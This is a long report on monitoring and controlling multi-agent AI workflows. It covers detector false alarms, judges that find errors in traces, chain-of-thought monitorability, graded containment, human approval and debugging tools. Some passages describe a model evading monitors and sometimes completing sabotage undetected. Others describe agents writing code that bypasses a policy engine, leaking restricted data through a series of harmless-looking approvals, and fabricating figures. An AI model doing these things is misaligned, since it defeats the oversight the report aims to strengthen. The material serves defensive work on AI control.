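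Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged. The detector is meant to find cyber misuse by the people directing the agents, not misaligned agents in general.

| Outcome of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be violations, the share would be only 8%. Most of the flagged work was legitimate but looked risky, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. These are the company's own figures, and Snowflake does not present them as accuracy in production. Because reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, the figures reveal nothing about the cases that the detector missed. (A figure of 98.2% accuracy on the same page belongs to Snowflake's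 plans, not to this review.)

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

*Recall* is the share of violations that a monitor flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are real violations. If a proportion *p* of sessions violate a policy, and the monitor has recall *r* and flags a proportion *f* of compliant sessions, then

precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 sessions contain a violation. A monitor with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of compliant sessions would catch 180 of the 200 and raise 4,990 false alarms among the other 99,800. Only 180 of its 5,170 flags would be right, or 3.5%, which is close to Snowflake's share. Many other combinations of numbers would give the same result.

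A second pass helps because it reduces the false-alarm rate *f*. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous, and apply Anthropic's error rates to 10,000 calls. The first pass flags about 9 dangerous calls and 849 harmless ones, for a precision of 1%. After the second pass, about 8 dangerous and 40 harmless calls remain flagged, and precision is 17%. False alarms still add up over a long run. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call gives a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 checked calls.

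Published tests tend to understate this problem because violations make up a far larger share of their runs than of ordinary work. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language-model judge without context flagged 20 of 38 violating runs and 13 of 34 safe ones, so 61% of the runs it flagged were violations. If only one run in a hundred were a violation, that share would fall to 1.4% at the same error rates.

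Low precision can also mean that the monitor is bad. *PROBE* (2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts with those of two of its researchers, who read 207 cases and found 42 violations. The judge caught 38 of them, a recall of 90%, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases, so its precision was 24%. Flagging cases at random would have given 20%, so the rarity of violations does not explain this result. On one policy that the researchers rated critical, none of the judge's flags was correct. Snowflake does not say how many sessions its detector examined, so readers can't tell from its figures which explanation applies.

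False alarms also take up people's time. Snowflake's reviewers had to read 29 sessions for each confirmed case. If each review took 15 minutes, they would spend about seven hours per confirmed case. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

Missed violations take even more work to find. In the invented example, 20 violations remain among 94,830 unflagged sessions, so a reviewer who sampled at random would find about one in every 4,700 sessions. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor flags takes less work, but this measures recall only for the kinds of violation that someone thought to plant.

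### Finding errors in long traces

*TRAIL* (2025) is a common test of whether models can find errors in agent traces. It contains 148 traces in OpenTelemetry format, in which people marked 841 errors, such as planning mistakes and failed tool calls. Some traces come from a team of research agents working on questions from the GAIA test. The others are much longer and come from a single coding agent working on SWE-bench tasks.

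Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, compared two ways of using a model on these traces. One gives it the whole trace in a single call. The other examines each step separately, adds checks of the run as a whole, and combines the findings. The table gives the share of reported errors that matched a human annotation:

| Judge | GAIA, right step | GAIA, right step and type | SWE-bench, right step | SWE-bench, right step and type |
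|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, whole trace (2025) | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Length was part of the problem. Between 23% and 29% of the SWE-bench traces were too long for the three 2026 models, and Madvil and colleagues left those traces out of the whole-trace scores. Madvil and colleagues tested the newer models, while the original benchmark team produced the Gemini 2.5 result, so the newer models' lower scores do not show that models got worse.

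These percentages may overstate the gain because they measure only precision, so a judge that reported only its surest findings could score well while missing most errors. A measure that combines precision and recall for each type of error rose much less, from 0.434 to 0.547 on GAIA and from 0.504 to 0.698 on SWE-bench. The researchers work for Deepchecks and were testing their own framework.

These errors are not governance violations either, and checking each step separately has the weakness shown by the quarterly report example. Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to find two figures in a video but made them up. The step checks caught a badly formed tool call and the invented figures, but missed the poor search and the wasted effort. The checks of the whole run caught all of these problems except the tool call.

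Newer models do not necessarily make better judges. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gave several models 60 failed runs and 10 successful ones from the same agent, and asked them to find the mistake if there was one:

| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (each) | 59 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
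| OpenAI o3 | 45 of 60 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-6 judges found a mistake in almost every run, so a flag from them carried no information about whether the run had failed. Ten successful runs are too few for a precise false-alarm rate, but the direction is plain. (A judge that correctly flags a run may still pick the wrong step, which is a separate problem.)

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured the same weakness under tighter control. He inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, so that each faulty run had a clean twin. In four categories, the faults did not change the final reply, so a model given only the customer's request and the reply received the same text for both runs. A model with 14 billion parameters still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in these categories. This apparent recall was only the rate at which it flagged runs whether or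 not they contained a fault. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which here gives zero.

Models did much better when their instructions said what to check. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault in those four categories and none of 100 clean runs. In Xu's test, telling the monitors to check whether a value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Both tests used simple, known faults, which are also the easiest for a company to catch with a written rule instead. Still, "check that a person approved this recipient" is probably a better instruction than "look for policy violations".

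Agreement between a judge and a rule can mislead in the same way as recall. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a deterministic rule with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,917 traces, to see whether the tool results supported the agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of the traces. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so two unrelated checks with those rates would agree 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

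κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09,

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. AgentLTL's explanation is that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The figures do not fit that well, because they imply that only about 38% of the answers the judge accepted also passed the rule.

### Should the monitor read the agent's reasoning?

A model's reasoning text, its *chain of thought*, may reveal an aim or plan that its actions alone do not. If the mail agent wrote that the consultancy should not receive revenue figures and then sent the report anyway, an investigator would have evidence that this was more than an oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, argued for monitoring this text alongside other safety methods and warned that the ability to do so may be fragile.

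A model's text can be useful to a monitor without being a complete account of the model's computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define *monitorability* as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about the agent's behaviour. They give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, which is harmless because the monitor can fill in that step. Monitoring fails when the text omits information that the monitor needs, or includes it in a form that the monitor cannot interpret.

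OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning text as reassuring. Astra weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI's safety overview says that it controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is harder to monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the monitors sometimes missed sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come mainly from such adversarial tests, and that it found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text.

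Fortune (2026) reported that a new architecture in Astra leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the original press report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

Developers could also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable, because the model may learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to avoid such training where they can and to publish tests of monitorability, but it does not go as far as recommending that they publish the reasoning itself. Companies that receive only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, will have to rely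 mostly on the model's actions.

Anthropic's action classifier does not receive the agent's reasoning and can block a dangerous command even when that reasoning looks innocent. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a harmful plan behind harmless-looking actions. Anthropic calls the two complementary, and it makes sense to run them separately so that an agent's persuasive explanation cannot affect how its actions are classified.

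### When the monitor and the agent share errors

A monitor can repeat the agent's misreading of a policy, and a second monitor can repeat the first one's errors. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, together they miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same cases. In the latter case, the company pays for a second monitor that catches no additional violations.

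Real judges can be far from independent. On 57 runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave exactly the same answer 52 times, while GPT-5.5 and o3 did so 21 times. Both GPT-6 judges also wrongly flagged all ten successful runs, so their agreement did not always mean they were right. Similarly, two leading models certified all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of Xu's own test as sound. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. This pattern gave the answer away and invalidated three of his findings.

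One option is to monitor an agent with a different model. AgentLTL used a judge that was not among the agents it tested, which at least prevents a model from grading itself. But a model's name is a poor guide to how independent its judgments will be. GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.5 on 24 of the 57 runs but matched GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14, despite the closer name. A company would do better to compare candidate monitors on its own runs and look at which violations they miss in common.

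Another response is to give the monitor something the agent did not have, such as an explicit procedure or an independent record. Xu found that six models averaged 68.2% when given only the true stored value, but all six scored 100% when also given a rule for comparing it with the answer. For the quarterly report, this would mean giving the monitor the ledger's label and the approval record, and spelling out the comparison. A state machine could then do the check, which is a reason to use a written rule instead of a language model to detect each recurring violation.

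A human reviewer provides a different kind of check from a classifier, but only when paying attention. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the software replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live system. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

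## What can be done once a violation is detected or predicted?

When a monitor reports or predicts a violation, the company can end the run or change it so that the agents can continue at lower risk. Kaptein and colleagues point out that ending a run limits the damage but reduces the value of the work. The table lists eight interventions, from least to most disruptive.

| Intervention | What it needs | What it cannot repair |
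|---|---|---|
| Log the violation and send an alert | A person or program that receives the alert | Harm done before anyone responds |
| Add a warning to the agent's context | Access to the agent's next input | Steps already taken, or an agent that ignores the warning |
| Ask a person | A way to hold the action, and someone available to decide | A careless decision |
| Narrow permissions | Tool access that can change during a run | The agents' knowledge of data they have already read |
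| Pause the run | Control over every agent, and a saved state | Missed deadlines, and actions under way in other systems |
| Undo an action | A reverse operation and a record of the earlier state | Anything outside the company's control, such as a delivered e-mail |
| Isolate an agent | A separate environment, and a block on the agent's messages | Results that other agents have already received |
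| Stop the workflow | Authority to end every agent and cancel waiting calls | Completed actions, and work left half done |

A more disruptive intervention is not necessarily more effective. Holding the e-mail to the consultancy prevents the violation, but stopping the whole workflow a second after the e-mail is sent does not.

Many actions can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a sent e-mail by restoring the agents to a checkpoint. It can only ask the recipient to delete the message. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) tested control software for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, and rollback succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some of the robot's actions, such as inspecting an area, had nothing to reverse, and attempts to reverse the others failed about one time in ten.

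### Graded containment in MI9

MI9, the monitoring framework from the previous sections, arranges its responses in four levels:

1. The agent keeps working, but the software records more and asks a person about high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses some of its tools or gets safer versions, such as read-only access.
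4. The agent moves to an environment where tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

Wang and colleagues prefer these levels to termination because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Stopping a trading agent halfway, for example, may leave the bank holding a position without the trade meant to offset its risk. The right level depends on the agent and the situation, including how much money is at stake and whether anyone can reverse the action. In their investment bank example, the bank monitors a trading agent more closely if the agent departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, removes tools if it uses an unauthorised financial instrument, and isolates it if its position exceeds 150% of the limit.

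The levels would need adapting for the quarterly report. At *s*₇, sending the e-mail is the mail agent's current task, so the second level would allow it. The fourth level would stop the e-mail, but the simulated tool might still return "Delivered", and the orchestrator would then tell the analyst that the report had been sent. Isolating an agent therefore also requires holding back its messages to the other agents.

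### Three interventions in the quarterly-report run

The least disruptive way to change this run is to add a warning. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes software that can work out what the warning should contain. It stores each rule as a logical formula and rewrites the formula after every step to express what the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, the e-mail rule is that if an agent reads restricted data, nothing may go outside until a person approves it. The ledger query at *s*₄ meets that condition, so the rule becomes "send nothing outside until a person approves it". The software can put that sentence into the agent's prompt.

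The warning would need to go to the mail agent as well as the orchestrator, because the mail agent has no record of the ledger query. The orchestrator could then drop the consultancy from the list or ask a manager before the handover, but nothing forces it to do either.

The policy engine could instead narrow permissions by withdrawing access to outside addresses for the rest of the run as soon as the ledger returns its table. The eleven employees could still receive the report. The e-mail tool should explain the refusal so that the mail agent can remove the twelfth address and try again. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways that nobody anticipated. For example, if the mail agent received only an error, it might put the report in a folder that the consultancy can open.

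The engine could also hold the e-mail at *s*₇ and ask a manager, who could approve it, refuse it, or approve it for the eleven employees only. If the manager is away, all twelve recipients wait, unless the mail agent sends the internal copies separately.

### Checking before and after an action

A check that runs before an action can use the tool's name and arguments but not its result. A check that runs afterwards can also use the result, but it is too late to prevent harm from that action. At *s*₇, a check that runs before the e-mail is sent can hold it. If the check runs after the e-mail is sent, it can raise an alert and the company can ask the consultancy to delete the report, but the consultancy will already have it.

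A policy engine still needs both kinds of check, because the result of one step can show that a later step must not run, as the result of *s*₄ does for *s*₇.

Checking beforehand also works only if agents cannot skip it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent itself calls the policy engine, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through the engine before it runs. They regard only the enforced kind as a guarantee. Even enforced compliance fails if an agent writes code that bypasses the engine.

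A long action can also become a violation after it has started. Qin and colleagues tested this by running 1,000 simulated robot trials for each of several designs. In half of the trials, the robot attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the rest, a permitted action went wrong partway through, for instance because a person came close or the arm used too much force.

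| Design | Unauthorised actions stopped beforehand | Violations detected during an action | Successful recoveries from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each robot skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Fuller checks beforehand (two published designs) | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% and 38.3% |
| Checks before and during the action, with managed recovery | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

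The fuller advance checks stopped as many unauthorised actions as the complete system, but they missed everything that went wrong later. An office workflow has the same problem if an agent starts a mailing to 10,000 customers and some withdraw consent before it finishes.

The researchers set the probability that the simulated monitor would detect a violation, and their settings averaged 60%, so the 61.3% does not measure how well a real monitor would work.

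### The race between detection and harm

If a monitor catches a violation with probability *s* at each check, and the checks are independent, the probability that it has caught the violation after *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

With *s* = 0.6, this gives 60% after one check, 84% after two and 93.6% after three. Later checks help only if they happen before the harm is complete. The e-mail with the quarterly report took 2.8 seconds to send. If a monitor checks once every ten seconds, a check has a 28% chance of falling within that time, so the monitor would catch the e-mail in only 0.28 × 0.6, or about 17%, of runs. Even then, the e-mail could be stopped only if the mail server could cancel a message it had started to send.

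Slower harm leaves more time to intervene, but some of the damage may be done before a monitor detects it. Suppose an agent starts copying 10,000 customer records to an outside server at 100 records a second. If the monitor checks every 30 seconds, up to 3,000 records could be copied before the first check, even if the monitor can then stop the copying at once.

| When the monitor catches it | Probability | Records already copied |
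|---|---|---|
| After 30 seconds | 60% | 3,000 |
| After 60 seconds | 24% | 6,000 |
| After 90 seconds | 9.6% | 9,000 |
| Not before the end | 6.4% | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 93.6% of such exports before they finish, but an average of 4,744 of the 10,000 records still get out. If the monitor only alerts a person who takes two minutes to respond, all 10,000 get out.

The checks may not be independent either. A monitor that never receives the ledger's "restricted" label will miss the e-mail violation however often it checks. In the robot simulation, repeated checks helped little. With *s* set to 0.6 throughout, the monitor detected 46.9% of violations. One violation in six involved a person near the robot, and the monitor ignored those violations at that setting. It detected about 56% of the others, close to the result expected from a single check and far below 93.6%.

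### Stopping one agent while others continue

If a monitor isolates the finance agent after *s*₄, the orchestrator still has the revenue table, and the run can still break the rule. The company has to follow the messages in the trace to find every agent that received the data, or something derived from it, and then restrict them all. MI9 can withdraw permissions from an agent and its subagents. When a subagent breaks a rule, MI9 can also more closely monitor the agent that delegated the work.

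Stopping an agent doesn't stop the work it has already handed to other agents. If the company stops the orchestrator between *s*₆ and *s*₇, the mail agent still has the report and the distribution list. The company could send a cancellation to every agent and wait for each to confirm it. A gateway that blocks any further call with the run's trace identifier is safer, because it doesn't rely on the agents to stop themselves. However, it wouldn't block calls from an agent that had started a new trace.

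The orchestrator may also treat the stop as an ordinary failure and give the same task to another mail agent, so the policy engine should apply the restriction to the whole run. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision of an entire trading desk, so it makes sense to stop the agents that trade before the agents that supervise them.

Restarting a run can remove the protection. If the policy engine treats the restart as a new run, its state machine begins in Clear, although the orchestrator may still have the revenue figures in memory. The e-mail would then go out without approval. The restarted run should inherit the Restricted state from the old one.

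Neither the stopped agent nor the agent that gave it the work should be able to lift the stop. The analyst waiting for the report is also a poor choice, because they have a reason to hurry. A company could give this authority to whoever is responsible for the policy. MI9 already uses lists of who may delegate which permissions, and the same lists could include who may restart a run. The log should record each restart as a step, with the name of the person who authorised it.

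### When the policy engine fails

If the policy engine crashes or stops responding, the company can *fail open*, which lets actions proceed without checks, or *fail closed*, which blocks them. Qin and colleagues chose to fail closed by default, but acknowledge that blocking actions can itself cause failures when an operation can't wait.

The better choice depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that an action breaks a rule, *H* the cost of the violation and *D* the cost of blocking a compliant action. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

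*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

In an invented example, 1% of the e-mails that agents send outside the company break a rule. Each violation costs $50,000, and delaying a compliant e-mail costs $20. Letting an e-mail through then costs $500 on average and blocking it costs $19.80, so the company should block it. If a web search has a 0.01% chance of a $1,000 violation and delaying it costs $5, allowing it costs $0.10 on average and blocking it costs about $5, so the company should allow it. A trade that offsets an existing risk may also be worth allowing, because delaying it can be very costly. During an outage, a company could therefore let agents keep reading public sources while it queues their outside messages.

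The usual violation rate may be a poor estimate of *p* during an outage, because if the system fails open, an attacker who can overload the policy engine can disable the rules before acting.

The engine also has to recover its records when it restarts. If it has lost the entry for the ledger query and restarts in the Clear state, it will allow the e-mail. A company can avoid this by storing the state outside the engine, or by treating every run as Restricted until someone has rebuilt its history from the log.

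### Violations prevented and tasks lost

Few experiments measure both how many violations an intervention prevents and how much useful work is lost as a result. MI9 stopped 57.8% of attempted violations in its synthetic scenarios, but Wang and colleagues deliberately did not measure task success. Their results therefore don't show whether graded containment preserves more work than termination, which is the main argument for using it.

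Qin and colleagues report that their software never rejected an authorised action. They attribute this to the clear distinction between authorised and unauthorised actions in the simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use. They do not report an overall task completion rate.

Their main result on prevention also looks too favourable. They report that the robot carried on after 22.2% of the violations that arose during an action, compared with 100% without monitoring. But the monitor missed 38.7% of these violations. In a separate test with the monitor's detection probability set to zero, the reported rate was 79.6% instead of the expected 100%, probably because the measure leaves out cases in which the monitor's settings made it ignore a nearby person. If the measure included every undetected violation, the 22.2% would rise to 38.7%.

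Alamdari and colleagues measured both violations and progress on the task. Their agents delivered packages, cooked meals or mixed paints in text-based simulations, under rules such as delivering one package before another. At each step, the software generated several possible continuations and estimated the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If that chance exceeded a threshold, it tried one of three interventions:

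- It generated five possible outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added a warning based on what remained of the rule.
- It replaced the output with one from the same model, prompted only to follow the rules and not to complete the task.

Each method ran 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and there was no significant loss of task performance. This is encouraging because the agents already received the rules at every step, so the interventions improved on ordinary prompting.

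Several limitations weaken this result. One of the three interventions may look better by chance, and a company would have to find out which one suits its own agents. A test with 40 runs can also miss a modest loss of performance. The models were chosen because they broke rules often enough to study, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have less to gain.

The forecasts also leave out future tool results. At *s*₃, a forecast could include the finance agent's ledger query but not the "restricted" label that the ledger would return. The forecast would become useful only after *s*₄, and by then the engine could apply the e-mail rule directly.

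The household tests of ProbGuard in an earlier section show the trade-off more clearly. Warning the agent reduced task completion far less than stopping it did, but allowed more unsafe outcomes. For the quarterly report, it would be sensible to warn the agents after *s*₄ and still hold the e-mail at *s*₇ if they propose it without approval. Most runs would then need no interruption, and the company would not have to rely on the warning.

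### Human approval in practice

Approval takes up reviewers' time, so a company has to decide which actions need it. If its agents propose 300 outside e-mails a day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take ten hours. If only one in ten follows a read of restricted data, a policy engine can check the earlier steps and send only those e-mails to reviewers, which reduces the time to one hour. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this selective approach, with a policy that sets when approval is needed, what the reviewer is shown and what the approval permits afterwards.

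Reviewers need enough evidence to decide but have little time to read a long trace. Qin and colleagues propose an interface that shows the proposed action, its context, the risk and the reason for asking the reviewer. For the quarterly report, the manager should see the full message, the one outside address and the ledger's "restricted" label. These should come directly from the log, not from an agent's summary.

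The manager should also see earlier approvals. An agent could ask to send the consultancy one region's revenue at a time until the consultancy had the whole restricted table, and each request might look reasonable by itself. Kaptein and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching the approval stage through a series of harmless-looking steps like these.

The available evidence suggests that people approve too readily. Anthropic's paid testers, described in the previous section, refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Reviewers also have little reason to stay alert when violations are rare. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time.

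Software can make an agent wait for approval, but that does not improve the reviewer's decision. In the robot simulation, the approval stage blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the researchers generated the approvals at random, so they did not test human judgement. If 100 dangerous requests went to reviewers who behaved like Anthropic's testers, the software would hold all 100 for review and the reviewers would approve about 86. A company that relies on approval, including for the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems, should therefore test its reviewers. It can occasionally insert a dangerous request that cannot take effect and count how often they refuse it.

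## How do people inspect and steer a long run?

The quarterly-report run fits in a seven-row table that a manager can read in a minute. Real runs can be far longer. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, started subagents 79 times and generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by subagents. Nobody will read all of that, so people use displays that show part of a trace, with each kind of display suited to a different question.

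| Display | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or timeline of spans | Which operation started which, and how long did each take? | What the agents wrote, and which earlier results a step relied on |
| List of messages by agent | What did the agents tell one another? | Changes to files and other systems that no message mentions |
| Graph of who called whom | Which agents worked together, and how often? | The order of the calls |
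| Two runs side by side | Where did the runs diverge? | Whether the difference was chance |
| Groups of similar runs | Which problems recur across thousands of runs? | Rare events, and the details of any single run |

A plain graph is a poor choice for checking the e-mail rule. Its arrows from the orchestrator to the research, finance and mail agents would look the same if the e-mail had gone out before the ledger query. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), a tool for runs of coding agents, reduces this problem by labelling actions with their phase of work and linking the graph to the underlying steps.

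A timeline's scale can also mislead. Transect gives every output of the main agent the same width, so an hour's wait takes up no more space than a second's. That makes the work easier to follow, but a reviewer checking whether approval came within 60 seconds needs a timeline in clock time.

A failure can be easy to miss in a list of messages if the agents never mentioned it. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested their debugger on a program-repair agent with a bug that stopped it from applying its changes to the code. The agent's tool still returned a success message. The debugger shows the actual file changes beside the messages, which made the discrepancy easy to spot.

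### AGDebugger: going back and changing a message

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues first interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had built multi-agent systems. The developers saved each run as one text file, often with 50 to 100 or more long messages, and read it afterwards to find the mistake. They couldn't pause a run that was going wrong or return to the last good point. After each change to a prompt, they had to restart the run, wait for the agents to reach the difficult part, and hope that the same error recurred.

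The researchers built AGDebugger to address these problems and tested it on two failed runs by a team of five agents. In one, the agents gave the wrong number when asked how many at bats a particular baseball player had in 1977. The log had 71 messages and 6,368 words. In the other, they gave the wrong answer when asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. That log had 90 messages and 7,230 words.

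AGDebugger holds messages in a queue. The user can let the queue run, release one message at a time, or pause and send a new message to one agent or to all of them. The user can also return to an earlier message and either retry from there or edit it first. The tool then restores the agents to their state at that point and continues in a new branch, keeping the old one available. An overview shows each branch as a column of coloured blocks, one per message, so the user can see whether the edited run involved different agents or kinds of message.

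Going back to an earlier point in a run requires restoring the agents' state, such as the web page open in a browser, as well as deleting the later messages. AGDebugger therefore saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agents' state from which the run can resume, before it processes each message. For the web-browsing agent, the checkpoint contains the page's address and the position on the page, but not the state of scripts running on the page or anything stored on the website's servers.

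Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy. A complete copy would be cumbersome and probably impossible to restore, and the agent looks at its situation again before it continues anyway. This is reasonable for finding out why an agent misread a table of statistics. It is less reasonable if the page contained a half-finished order, since the website may have kept the order when the agent went back. (How exactly a run can be repeated is the subject of the next section.)

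Going back also can't undo a sent e-mail, as Epperson and colleagues acknowledge. If someone returned the quarterly-report run to *s*₆, removed the consultancy from the list and continued, the eleven employees would receive the report twice.

### What happened when people used it

In the first half of the user study, six people each spent 15 minutes on each of two failed runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and, for the other, a reduced version that could not go back to earlier messages. They had the correct answers and had to describe what went wrong. On average they read for about ten minutes before trying any edits. Five of the six preferred the full version, but the descriptions of the errors were equally good with both.

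In the second half, eight other people received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. They made 24 edits between them. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

Only two of the eight got the agents to the correct answer, and both had edited a message near the start of the run. One told the agents to try writing code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the instructions for using the table. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model also receives all the earlier messages, which may outweigh the new one. This explanation is plausible, but two successes are too few to establish it.

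Participants found it hard to write good edits without knowing how the agents worked. Some told the web agent to visit three sites before replying, although it could carry out only one action per instruction. Nobody changed an agent's system prompt or model, apparently for fear of breaking something. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, since a model can respond differently to the same message. After several attempts, one participant told the agents in capital letters not to summarise the whole page.

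The study provides little evidence about how well AGDebugger would work elsewhere. The eight participants all came from the company that built the tool, and they worked on only two tasks. Even if they had been a random sample of developers, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. The second half of the study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done as well by rewriting the first prompt and starting again. Participants do seem to have liked being able to go back, and rated its usefulness 4.9 out of 5 on average.

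### Where a person can step in

AGDebugger pauses between messages, but an agent can use several tools between receiving one message and sending the next. In the quarterly-report run, the last chance to pause would therefore come before the mail agent processes the handover. AgentStepper can pause before and after every model call and tool call, so a developer could look at the twelve addresses at *s*₇ and delete the outside one before the e-mail tool runs. Hutter and Pradel changed only 39 to 42 lines of code to add their debugger, AgentStepper, to each of three existing coding agents.

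Stopping at every call is impractical for someone who supervises many agents at once. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this situation that shows a feed of each agent's activity and a timeline in clock time. A user can interrupt an agent with a message, or edit its task description, which the agent reviews after finishing its current turn. If the agent is about to send an e-mail, only the interruption would come soon enough to stop it.

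AgentGUI can also leave some of the steering to a model that audits an idle agent's work and returns it with comments. In a test with small models, the task completion rate rose after one audit from 44% to 78% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 98% for a 9-billion-parameter model. The comparison was between results before and after the audit, so part of the gain may come from having another attempt. The scoring program checked whether the requested files were present, which doesn't show whether the agent followed any rules in producing them.

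### Searching and grouping thousands of runs

A company with thousands of runs first has to find the ones worth reading. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 runs, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work.

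Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, summarises transcripts, searches them by meaning and groups similar ones. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common way to use it. A model first answers the same question about each transcript, such as whether and why the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A model then groups the answers by cause. For vague concepts such as "cheating", Transluce provides tools that turn the concept into a detailed procedure for the model to follow, and people can also label runs themselves.

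The first step treats each transcript separately, so it can miss a violation that spans two runs, such as the earlier example of revenue figures carried over in an agent's memory.

Grouping can correct a wrong impression from average scores. In an example from 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of command-line tasks. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce concludes that time-outs caused the drop. This is likely, but some of the runs that timed out might have failed anyway. Rerunning them with a longer limit would test this.

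AISI similarly uses transcripts to find failures that don't reflect an agent's real ability, such as software bugs or refusals. AISI says it worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this purpose. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes programs called scanners, which either look for a fixed pattern or use a language model to answer a question. For the e-mail rule, a company could use a pattern to find every message to an outside address, then use a model to check only those runs. Users can test a scanner on examples people have already labelled, which is worth doing because of the high false-alarm rates described earlier.

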